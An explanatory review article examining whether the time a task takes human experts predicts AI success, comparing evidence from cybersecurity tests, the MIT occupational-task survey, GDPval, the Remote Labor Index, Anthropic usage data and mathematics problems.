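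The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed human experts on over a third of its own cybersecurity tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Its 2026 publication *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes time horizons as "inexact predictors", because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and completes others easily that people find hard. AISI still considers timed human attempts a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives.

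Saturation also affects AISI's tests. Even with each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates across the whole set are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

The limit keeps the scale usable, but it may also create some of the slope. If tasks that take people longer also require more tokens, a fixed budget will run out on those tasks first. Human time would then predict failure partly because it predicts how much text a model has to read and write. Peters's limits could have had a similar effect, since a model had at most 25 actions per contest problem, whether it was a two-minute problem or one that had taken the fastest human team 25 hours.

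Robotics researchers have fitted a trend line like METR's, but to AI scores instead of human completion time. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) reports that the best models' average score on six manipulation tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The score gives credit for partial progress, and the strongest models reached 45% to 48% while rarely finishing a task. This trend can't show whether tasks that take people longer are harder for robots. Nguyen and Fithian think human time may not be the best scale for robotics. They propose first estimating each task's difficulty from AI results, then checking how well human time, or any other candidate, predicts it. Their benchmark for a good predictor is a correlation of about 0.71 with difficulty, which means it accounts for half of the variation.

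## Does human time predict AI success on the tasks of ordinary occupations?

Human completion time barely predicted AI success in the largest test outside software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by MIT FutureTech, collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers to tasks from across the US economy. Answers to tasks that take people several days passed only a little less often than answers to half-hour tasks. How far this applies to real occupational work depends on how the researchers turned that work into chatbot prompts.

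### How the study worked

Mertens and colleagues started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. They had GPT-4 judge whether a text-only language model could cut the time a worker spends on each task by at least 10%, and 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks passed. GPT-5 then wrote six concrete examples of each task, in about 150 words or fewer. It also checked that each example required only a written answer and contained all the information needed to produce one.

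The July 2026 revision of the study covers 6,648 of these tasks and about 12,000 examples. The answers came from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Every model received the same instructions, including a 700-word limit.

The raters were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid surveys. Each rater confirmed that an example was realistic and representative, then scored answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a hypothetical manager would view it. A 7 meant the answer was "minimally sufficient" without edits, an 8 meant it was of average quality, and a 9 meant it was superior. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a success. They replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed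 attention checks, implausible times and similar problems.

The MIT times are raters' own estimates, not timed attempts like METR's, since nobody performed the tasks. Nearly all the raters gave their estimates after reading the AI answers.

### A nearly flat curve

The fitted curve, with human completion time $t$ in minutes, is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.017 - 0.269\,\log_{10} t$$

A tenfold increase in human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which is a drop of 6.6 percentage points from the average success rate of 60%. The effect is clearly not zero (the 95% confidence interval is about 0.24 to 0.30), but it is small. Per doubling of human time, the slope is 0.08 (an odds ratio of 1.08), compared with METR's cut-off of 0.25 (an odds ratio of 1.28).

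The table compares the MIT curve with a curve that has the same success rate on the median MIT task but METR's average software slope of 0.6 per doubling. Four-fifths of the ratings are for tasks that take between half an hour and 25 hours.

| Human completion time | Success, MIT curve | Success, slope 0.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 87% |
| 2 hours 45 minutes (median) | 60% | 60% |
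| 8 hours | 57% | 38% |
| 25 hours | 54% | 18% |

Such a flat curve gives absurd time horizons. The 50% horizon would be about 100 hours, and the 80% horizon about two and a half seconds. The horizons also depend heavily on the quality standard. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, the leading models of spring 2024 had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours if a score of 7 counted as success, but nine minutes if success required an 8.

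Human time also barely predicts whether a particular answer will pass. The fit has a pseudo-R² of 0.005, whereas Peters obtained values of 0.25 to 0.40 in cybersecurity. Yet when Mertens and colleagues sorted the tasks into ten groups by length and averaged the success rate in each, the logarithm of human time accounted for 91% of the variation between groups. With 100 groups, it accounted for 37%. Averaging hides the differences between tasks of similar length, so human time can predict group averages well even when it predicts individual results very poorly.

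### Waves and tides

The study's title refers to two ways AI could spread through the labor market. If the success curve is steep, progress resembles a crashing wave. AI goes from nearly always failing at tasks just beyond its reach to nearly always succeeding at them within a short period, and the workers who do those tasks get little warning. If the curve is flat, progress resembles a rising tide, because success rates rise gradually on short and long tasks alike.

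If a system's horizon grows sixteenfold, its success rate on a task four times as long as its original horizon rises from 23% to 77% with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, but only from 46% to 54% with a slope of 0.08. A rising tide can still be fast, because a flat curve can move up quickly. The study found that models were improving by 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

Much of the coverage took the rising-tide metaphor further than the data supported. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) presented the study as a correction to the picture of sudden surges drawn from METR's work. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 452*, Clark (2026) predicted "a general rising tide of automation appearing in most places". The blog post *Rising Tides*, by a self-described layperson who worked through the paper with several chatbots, objects to "most places". The study covers text-based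 work that passed a screen for AI usefulness, judged against a low standard.

That objection is fair, and "overturns" is also too strong, because a flat curve for one set of tasks can't refute a steep curve for another. A 60% success rate doesn't mean that AI could take over 60% of the work, because the prompts included information that an employer might find costly to assemble, and the study doesn't account for the cost of deploying AI. Mertens told MIT Sloan that work is "more likely to be reorganized between humans and AI" than whole occupations are to disappear.

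### Differences between occupations

The flat overall curve could hide steep curves in some occupations, so the researchers also fitted one for each O\*NET job family. In the July revision, personal care and service has the steepest slope, at −0.39 per tenfold increase in human time. That is less than half as steep as METR's minimum of −0.83 on the same scale. About half of the families, including legal work, have no detectable slope.

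Some families without a detectable slope may have too few ratings. The March version had about 17,000 ratings in all, and some of its results show how uncertain the slopes were.

| Job family (March version) | Ratings | Success | Slope per tenfold | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 485 | 69% | −0.93 | 0.27 |
| Architecture and engineering | 580 | 53% | −0.45 | 0.18 |
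| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1,035 | 55% | −0.41 | 0.12 |
| Management | 1,920 | 53% | −0.31 | 0.10 |
| Computer and mathematical | 1,955 | 56% | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Business and financial operations | 1,475 | 57% | −0.20 | 0.12 |
| Office and administrative support | 1,865 | 63% | −0.17 | 0.10 |
| Legal | 250 | 47% | −0.04 | 0.32 |

Only about a quarter of the families had a statistically significant slope in March. With three and a half times as many ratings, that share grew to about half, and the outlier in personal care shrank from −0.93 to −0.39, so the families look more alike with more data. For legal work, the March figures were compatible with any slope from −0.67 to +0.59. That range doesn't rule out an effect of length on AI success in law, but it makes a slope as steep as METR's minimum unlikely.

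The type of work mattered about as much as its length. In March, AI answers passed 10 percentage points more often in office support than in management. On the July curve, success is 11 points lower for 25-hour tasks than for half-hour tasks.

The two effects also overlap, because AI tends to do worse in occupations with longer tasks. When the researchers compared only tasks within the same occupation, controlling for the raters' backgrounds, the slope flattened to −0.17, an odds ratio of 1.05 per doubling. A manager deciding which of a department's tasks to give to an AI system would therefore learn even less from human time than the overall curve suggests.

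### Larger and newer models

Larger models (those with more than 100 billion parameters) succeed more often than smaller ones at every task length in the data, but their lead shrinks from about 9 percentage points on half-hour tasks to 6 points on 25-hour tasks. Their success falls more steeply as tasks get longer, with a slope of −0.32 per tenfold increase in human time, against −0.23 for smaller models. Models released in 2025 beat older ones by 8 or 9 points at both lengths, and their slope is practically the same.

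This is hard to reconcile with the idea that size mainly helps a model get through longer chains of steps, since larger models should then have their greatest advantage on long tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may demand extra training in how to combine short ones, which size alone doesn't provide. They also mention that small and large models may have had different release patterns, but the difference in slope remained when they controlled for release date.

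The result on newer models matters more for the use of human time as a scale. On GPQA Diamond, the link between human time and failure faded as models approached a perfect score. Saturation can't explain the flat curve on the occupational tasks, because the curve was already just as flat for the 2023 and 2024 models, which failed often.

### Why is the curve flatter than METR's?

METR's shortest tasks, which even weak models almost always get right, could make its curve steeper. Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data without them, but the slope only went from −1.08 to −0.99 per tenfold increase in human time. The range of the MIT tasks doesn't explain the difference in slope well either. Most of them take longer than 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks get steadily harder for AI above that length.

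(The figure of −1.08 is itself only about half of METR's average of 0.6 per doubling, which is 2.0 per tenfold. The likely reason is that METR fits a curve to each model, while the MIT researchers seem to have fitted one curve to all of them. By METR's figure, the software slope is more than seven times the MIT slope. By the MIT researchers' figure, it is four times.)

Pooling models with very different abilities flattens the curve. If two models have slopes of 0.6 per doubling and horizons of 15 minutes and 16 hours, their average success rate is 57% on one-hour tasks and 50% on two-hour tasks, so the pooled slope there is only 0.3. But the MIT slope hardly changed when the researchers allowed each model its own level of success, and the curves for individual models weren't systematically steeper than the pooled one. If anything, pooling occupations made the curve steeper, as the within-occupation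 slope of −0.17 indicates.

The researchers also fitted a Weibull curve, which was similarly flat. They concluded from a simulation that errors in the reported times were unlikely to have caused the flatness.

They think the nature of the tasks is a more important reason. METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a bug or implementing a known algorithm, whereas most occupational tasks have many acceptable answers and draw on a wider mix of skills. The study includes a model of how this could affect the slope. Suppose a task of length $T$ has a number of critical steps proportional to $T^\gamma$, and a model succeeds if it gets through all of them without a fatal error. With a suitable assumption about how the length of error-free runs varies, the result is a logistic curve:

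$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{constant} - \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,\log_{10} T$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the number of steps a model gets through before it fails varies from case to case. If the number of critical steps in software tasks grows in proportion to human time, $\gamma$ is 1, and a slope of 2.0 implies that $\sigma$ is 0.5. With the same $\sigma$, the MIT slope implies that $\gamma$ is about 0.13. An occupational task that takes a person ten times as long would then have only about a third more steps at which the AI could fail fatally.

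Mertens and colleagues interpret the differences between job families as differences in how tightly the steps of longer tasks depend on one another. But the slope gives only the ratio of $\gamma$ to $\sigma$. The curve would also be flat in a field where AI performance varied widely for reasons unrelated to task length, even if longer tasks had many more steps.

A flat curve across tasks doesn't show that a given task would stay equally easy if it were longer, because, as Zhao notes, time-horizon data never include the same task at two lengths. The researchers could test this by asking the same occupational question in a short and a long version.

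### Would a manager really accept the work?

A computer program could score METR's original tasks, but the MIT results rest on one person's opinion of what a hypothetical manager would think. Critics have mostly objected that the standard is too lenient. Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, stressed that most of the AI work was only "minimally sufficient". *Rising Tides* points out that a legal brief of that quality is no use if someone has to verify all of it, because checking it uses up the time saved.

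This is a good reason to distrust the 60% success rate, but it doesn't explain the flat slope. When Mertens and colleagues counted only scores of 8 or more as success, the slope was −0.30 for larger models and −0.22 for smaller ones. When they required a 9, it was −0.25 and −0.18. The stricter threshold lowered success rates at every task length but didn't widen the gap between short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues also suspect that raters on Prolific, a platform popular with AI developers, guessed that the answers came from AI. If that made them harsher or more lenient on all tasks, it too would mainly change the overall success rate.

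*Rising Tides* also raises the more damaging possibility that raters grew tired or lenient on longer tasks. A rater can check a restaurant bill in a minute but may accept a plan for a nine-month training program if it sounds professional. Leniency that increases with task length would hide a real slope. Raters who failed one attention check produced the same slope as those who failed none, so carelessness probably isn't responsible. But an attention check can't detect a rater who reads a long plan attentively and misses its flaws.

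Random mistakes in the verdicts also flatten the slope, because they pull every success rate towards 50%. But nearly 30% of all verdicts would have to be wrong for the true slope between half an hour and 25 hours to reach METR's minimum of 0.25 per doubling. If 20% were wrong, the true slope would be about 0.15. Only one rater judged each example, so the ratings don't show how often a second rater would have disagreed.

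The order of the answers caused a smaller problem. The survey didn't randomize it until February 2026. The slope was −0.36 in the data collected before then and flatter, at −0.24, in the larger, randomized part, which was better designed.

### A week's work in 700 words

The strongest reason for doubt is the format of the tasks. If the slope for occupational work were shallow because that work differs from software work, computing occupations should have a steep slope, but theirs was only −0.25 in March. No occupational family in the July revision is steeper than −0.39, while METR's software tasks have a slope of about −2.0. Computing occupations include network administrators and statisticians as well as programmers, but a gap that large suggests that how the MIT researchers posed and graded the tasks matters more than the field they came from.

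The study's examples are consistent with this. In a task rated at five minutes, a waiter has to write three checks for a table of five, with half-price appetizers and different taxes on food and alcohol. One model charged $6 for half a portion of calamari that should have cost $3, and one such error makes the bill wrong. In a task rated at one week, a training specialist has to design a leadership program for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees on a budget of $150,000, but the model only had to describe the program in no more than 700 words.

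A person who spent a week on the program would presumably talk to supervisors at both sites, negotiate with the union and revise the plan several times. The prompt leaves all of this out, because GPT-5 had instructions to include every fact needed for an answer. Only a short essay remains, and writing a plausible one may be no harder for a language model than getting the restaurant bill right. The one-week estimate therefore covers the whole job, although the score covers only the essay. *Rising Tides* considers the estimate much too generous. A third task is to outline a 30-minute tutoring session. Its rated time is also 30 minutes, which is the length of the session but not necessarily the time needed to write the outline.

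GPT-5's instructions would have evened out the tasks in other ways too. Each example had to describe one coherent situation, suit the skills of an experienced worker, and allow a good answer within three pages. Much of what makes long work harder than short work was therefore roughly constant by design. GPT-4's initial screen may have had a similar effect if the long tasks it rejected were the ones that AI handles worst. (*Rising Tides* also objects that the screening prompt told GPT-4 to consider technology expected within one or two years. That probably let in some tasks that were too hard for the models in the study, which would lower success rates without necessarily changing the slope.)

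The models also had only one attempt and no tools, so errors had little chance to build up over a long series of actions, which is usually why AI agents fail at long tasks. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025. Older and newer models had similar slopes, which suggests that more recent ones would have a higher but similarly flat curve on these prompts. That doesn't show how agents of late 2026 would do on the full week's work.

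Results differ on tests that ask for finished files. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in office software, reports that both people and AI agents scored lower on tasks that required more human labor. Its tasks are also much harder to pass. People scored zero on 29% of them, and Qwen3.7-Plus, the agent with the fewest zeros, scored zero on 38%. Because people's scores also fell, some of the decline may come from the scoring, since larger tasks have more requirements to miss. But an employer would also expect larger pieces of work to meet more requirements, and a 700-word answer avoids most of them.

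## Are longer professional projects harder for AI than shorter ones?

On OpenAI's GDPval test, AI systems matched human experts less often on longer tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, they succeeded at least as often on long projects as on short ones. Both tests require deliverables, the files that an employer or client would receive, whereas the MIT survey required only short written answers.

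### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each. In an example from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet.

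The experts reported how long each task takes in real life, and reviewers from the same occupation corrected errors. The resulting figures vary. For the 220 public tasks, the paper gives an average of 6.7 hours in one place, and an average of 9.5 hours with a median of 5 hours in another. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.3 hours for GDPval.

Other experts in the occupation scored each AI system by comparing its deliverable with the human one, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best system in the original study, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham. More recent results often come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 led the second edition of GDPval-AA with an Elo rating of 1861. Elo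 ratings rank the models against one another, so this rating doesn't show how often Opus 5 matches an expert.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks that took humans up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. They plotted this decline but didn't fit a curve to it, so it could be steep or shallow. Half of the public tasks take between 2.4 and 10 hours, a range of about two doublings. If a system matches the experts half the time at five hours, that rate would fall from 66% to 35% over this range with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, but only from 52% to 48% with a slope of 0.08, as in the MIT study.

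The win rate could also fall on longer tasks without the AI's work getting worse, because the expert spent more time on those tasks, and twenty hours of an expert's work may be harder to beat than two. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. Only about 29% of the verdicts were that the work was bad or catastrophic. A manager deciding which jobs to delegate would find it more useful to know whether such unusable work becomes more common as tasks get longer.

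### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include video, 3D modeling, architecture, graphic design, audio and data analysis. The freelancers' self-reported hours are available for 84% of the projects. The median is 11.5 hours, the average 28.9 and the maximum 450.

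Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they are reliable, because almost every deliverable failed. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring. They rechecked every success, and they found no wrongly rejected work when they re-examined 50 projects.

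The best agent in 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. The original paper doesn't break success down by human time, but it lists what each agent would have earned, and price correlated strongly with reported hours (0.785 on logarithmic scales). The projects Manus completed made up only 1.2% of the total value, but this doesn't show that it managed only small jobs, because a few very expensive projects account for much of the total. The six agents in the main results had about 25 successes between them, counting a project once for each agent that completed it. The average price of these successes was about $231, compared with a median of $200 for all projects, so they were not especially cheap jobs.

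The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) provided better evidence. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 6.3%. There were now enough successes to compare projects by how long they take humans, and the Center found that success rates were "flat to slightly rising" as projects got longer. It concluded that time horizons don't work on this test and said it would keep reporting the overall success rate.

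A steep slope would be hard to miss even though Fable 5 completed only 38 projects, because the projects vary so much in length. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of project length and the same overall score, Fable 5 would have completed about 29% of three-hour projects and 4% of 45-hour ones. A rough calculation puts the standard error of a slope estimated from these projects at about 0.1 per doubling. If the freelancers' hours are roughly right, a flat result rules out a slope like the one for software and makes even METR's minimum of 0.25 unlikely.

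The agents also had ample time and money. Each project could run for up to 24 hours on a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which the Center chose so that few projects would reach the limit. Tight limits may have made long tasks look harder in some cybersecurity tests, but that is less of a concern here. A second AI agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. If this review catches more errors than the agents' usual self-checking, it would itself reduce the effect of project length on performance.

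The Center's explanation is that the kind of work matters more than its length. A skilled professional can transcribe music quickly, but the models still can't do it reliably. Yet they finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours. Length could still matter within each kind of work. Suppose an AI system completes 10% of four-hour transcription projects and 3% of sixteen-hour ones, and 30% and 11% of coding projects of the same lengths. Each doubling of length multiplies both success rates by about 0.6. But if nine in ten of the four-hour projects are transcription and nine in ten of the sixteen-hour projects are coding, the overall success rate falls only from 12% to 10%. The Center's chart combines all kinds of work, so it can't rule out an effect of length within each kind. Even so, the time a project takes people is, by itself, almost no help in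 predicting whether AI can do it.

The choice of projects may also have made AI's success rate appear to depend less on project length. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those jobs. If writing jobs tend to be shorter than video or architecture projects, this removed many of the short jobs on which AI would have succeeded.

### Similar hours, different scores

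In their report for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with a third test, from the data company Mercor. This test, described in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), has 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. One task is to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law.

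| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 30% | 74% | 4% |
| Usual output | A written answer | Office documents | Video, images, 3D models, audio |
| Files supplied | Many irrelevant ones | Only what the task needs | Only what the project needs |
| Judge | An AI model with a checklist | Experts | Human evaluators |

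If human time determined difficulty for AI, APEX-Agents would be the easiest of the three, but AI systems did much better on GDPval.

GDPval tasks and the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects overlap in length more than their averages suggest. A quarter of GDPval's public tasks take ten hours or more, and half of the freelance projects take 11.5 hours or less. The median freelance project is a little over twice as long as the median GDPval task. Yet GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts on 71% of GDPval tasks, while at a lower reasoning setting it completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. Even if success fell with task length as steeply as it does in software, the difference in median length would only lower GPT-5.2's success rate from 71% to about 54%.

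File types probably explain much of the rest. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, which language models do best. The freelance projects need drawings, animations and 3D models that people judge by eye and ear. In the 2025 results, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of AI deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One agent made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Several of the successes were audio and image jobs that only required generating a single file, such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment or making a Halloween advertisement.

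AI systems also have trouble checking visual work. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. After Patwardhan and colleagues instructed it to convert every page into an image and inspect the result, the share of agents that did so rose from 15% to 97%, the squares disappeared, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Inspecting a 3D model is harder because the agent has to operate the design software. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge also had trouble judging such work, and passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%.

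Clients' requirements add to the difficulty. In the bathroom project, which took a freelancer 22 hours, the client wanted three bathroom designs with at least three views each, six furniture layouts for the apartment, and separate plans for lighting, electrical equipment and floor finishes. All of these have to match the apartment's measurements. An error in the floor plan could make every design and plan based on it wrong, much like a wrong step in a long program.

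This makes the flat curve more surprising, because longer projects should offer more chances for such errors. But a system that can't produce usable 3D models at all fails small 3D projects as well as large ones. The same effect occurs in problems that depend on a single idea.

A short time limit and missing software can't explain the whole gap between the two tests. At first, agents in the Remote Labor Index had a default limit of one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. Brand and Burnham report that the organizers extended the limit and added software before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed only about 4% of the projects.

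APEX-Agents is hard for reasons other than the length of its tasks. The tasks come with duplicate files and documents about unrelated clients, and agents cannot access the web. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's paper, describes it as testing sustained work under strict completion criteria, whereas GDPval tests the quality of the finished product. Mercor also used AI models during review to help make the tasks harder, which can raise difficulty for AI without adding much human time.

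Mercor's headline scores for APEX-Agents and its earlier test are averages over all tasks, so they don't show whether longer tasks are harder. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier test, which used 400 cases from banking, consulting, law and primary care. GPT-5 led with 67.0%. APEX-Agents, released a few months later, dropped the medical cases and added realistic files and applications. The best model at its release scored 24.0%, but the scoring also changed, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

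### Success in real conversations

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) relates human time to AI success in actual use. It sampled a million chat conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025, and a million exchanges through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Claude read each transcript, estimated how long a skilled person would have needed without AI, and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The report then compared average success with human time across the work tasks in O\*NET, the government catalogue that the MIT researchers also used.

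Through the API, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. If tasks in those groups typically take half an hour and seven hours, the slope is about 0.16 per doubling of task length, which is twice the MIT slope but still below METR's minimum. The line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. METR's software horizons at the time were similar, at about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and five for Opus 4.5, but the slope here is so shallow that a system with a 3.5-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of about half a minute.

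In the chat conversations, the success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. Appel and colleagues had to extend the fitted line to tasks of about 19 hours before it reached 50% success.

The time estimate and success rating behind each point both come from Claude's reading of the transcript, and this could create a false link between them or hide a real one. For example, if a conversation goes badly, Claude may conclude that the job was harder and would have taken a person longer. Anthropic developed the time estimates in an earlier study of 100,000 conversations, and they correlate with measured times on software tasks. Appel and colleagues compared Claude's success ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of chats. They describe all these measures as directionally accurate rather than exact.

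### Which jobs people hand over

METR gives every system the same tasks, but users choose which jobs to give Claude. If they don't give it the jobs they expect it to fail, its success rate in the usage data will be higher than it would be on all their work. This selection can also make the slope of success rate against task length steeper or shallower.

Suppose half of all jobs suit AI and half don't. On the suitable jobs, AI succeeds 90% of the time if the job takes a person half an hour and 70% if it takes four hours. On the unsuitable jobs, the rates are 50% and 10%. The table shows the usage data a researcher would see if people followed different rules for choosing which jobs to give AI.

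| What users hand over | Success, half-hour jobs | Success, four-hour jobs | Apparent slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every job | 70% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Every short job, but only suitable long ones | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Only suitable short jobs, but every long one | 90% | 40% | 0.87 |

The second rule makes sense if a failed attempt at a long job wastes a lot of time, because people will then be more careful with long jobs. The third makes sense if people care mainly about how much time they could save. If explaining a job to the AI and checking the result takes 20 minutes, a half-hour job is worth handing over only when the chance of success is above 67%, but for a four-hour job 8% is enough. (Checking longer work usually takes more time, so the real difference is smaller. GDPval's experts needed 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable that took a person 6.7 hours to make.)

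Appel and colleagues mention both considerations, but their data can't show which has the stronger effect. So neither the shallow slope in the API data nor the even shallower one in chats can show how much harder long jobs are for Claude.

Chat users can also correct the AI as it works. Each API record contains a single request and response, but a person in a chat can reject a bad outline before Claude writes the full document. A long job then becomes a series of shorter ones, with a person to catch mistakes after each one. Anthropic (2026) found in its June report that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in its chat and Cowork products took 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, which people use in a more hands-off way, the median was a single human prompt. The 19-hour figure thus describes people and Claude working together, while the Remote Labor Index measures what an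 AI system can do from a written brief alone.

The user's skill matters too. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group's conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed, and about three points more likely when both groups brought the same kind of task. Practice may explain some of the gap, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, and so be missing from the experienced group.

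For the same reasons, usage data are a poor way to track progress. Appel and colleagues warn that a more capable model may not improve the success rates in their chart, because people may then give it harder versions of the same tasks.

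## How well does solve time predict AI failure in mathematics?

A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and a computer can often check it, so lenient raters and demanding clients are mostly not a concern. Human completion times are harder to find. For contest problems, researchers usually know how long the organizers allowed but not how long people took. Unsolved problems, on which AI made its most striking progress in 2026, have no human completion time.

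### Litt's objection

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, doubts that solve time is a good way to think about difficulty. In an interview with Epoch AI, he gave the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that allows about an hour and a half per problem. The organizers chose that limit, so it only shows that the best students in the world can solve some of the problems that fast. A professional mathematician might take longer, because professionals "fiddle around" and don't have a contestant's motivation. Contestants also know that a small set of techniques will be enough, whereas researchers don't know in advance what will work.

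An olympiad problem can take a researcher longer than a contestant, even though the researcher knows more mathematics, so its human completion time depends on which skilled person is timed.

Litt doesn't have a better measure. The structure of a finished proof may be the best guide to how hard a problem was, but judging afterwards tempts people to call a problem easy once AI has solved it.

Litt does rely on time when the differences are large. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a comment in which Litt contrasted the hour and a half for an olympiad problem with the months or years that good research takes. Litt also told Epoch that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months, and that AI would soon saturate any test of tasks a person can do in a few hours. His objection applies most strongly to ranking problems by minutes and hours.

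### Long for people, quick for AI

Some problems take people a long time because the calculation is long. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a 2025 evaluation paid for by the model's developer, xAI, shows how differently a model can approach them. One AIME question asks where the parabola $y = x^2 - 4$ meets a copy of itself, rotated by 60 degrees around the origin, in the lower right quarter of the plane. A clever contestant notices that the rotation has the same effect on this parabola as a reflection. The crossing point must lie on the mirror line, and a quadratic equation gives the answer. Grok 4 and the other leading models wrote out the equation of the rotated curve, combined it with the original one, and solved

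$$3x^4 + 2\sqrt{3}\,x^3 - 25x^2 - 6\sqrt{3}\,x + 40 = 0$$

Doing this by hand is slow and easy to get wrong, but the models did it reliably. A contestant who sees the reflection shortcut might finish in two minutes, and one who doesn't might need fifteen. That difference has little to do with how hard the problem is for a model that doesn't use the shortcut.

AI can still fail at problems that need long calculations, depending on the tools it has. Another AIME question asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. Without code, this requires a lengthy analysis of separate cases, and Grok 4 got it right in only 2 of 100 attempts. With a short computer program, the problem is easy.

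Unfamiliar theory also slows people down. Litt explains that a person with limited knowledge works on a problem for a while, realizes that some intermediate fact would help, and then has to find out whether it is true. A model that has memorized the literature can recall the fact instead, so a question that tests a person's reasoning may only test the model's recall.

Much of the evidence comes from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of several hundred mostly unpublished problems, which range from undergraduate level to research. Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 records of OpenAI's o3-mini-high reasoning about these problems. They all found the model extremely knowledgeable, and on about two-thirds of the records they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results. Its main weakness was a lack of creativity. One mathematician suggested that an eighth-grade olympiad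 problem that needs a new idea might be harder for AI than counting the points on a hyperelliptic curve over a large finite field. Most adults would need years of study to understand the second task. If the mathematician was right, human completion time would rank the two tasks in the wrong order of difficulty for AI, at least if it included the time spent learning the theory.

The gap can be very large when the work is long but every step can be checked. In 1995 Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project in 2024 to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that Claude produced a complete version in 11 days, working largely on its own. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the model could find and fix its errors as it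 went, as in the earlier bookkeeping example.

### Short once someone sees it

Other problems take people a long time because the solution is hard to find, even though it is short. In a problem from the 2024 IMO, a snail called Turbo has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Turbo starts again whenever he meets a monster, but he remembers where it was. The question is how many attempts he needs to be certain of getting across. The answer is three, although one might expect it to be in the thousands.

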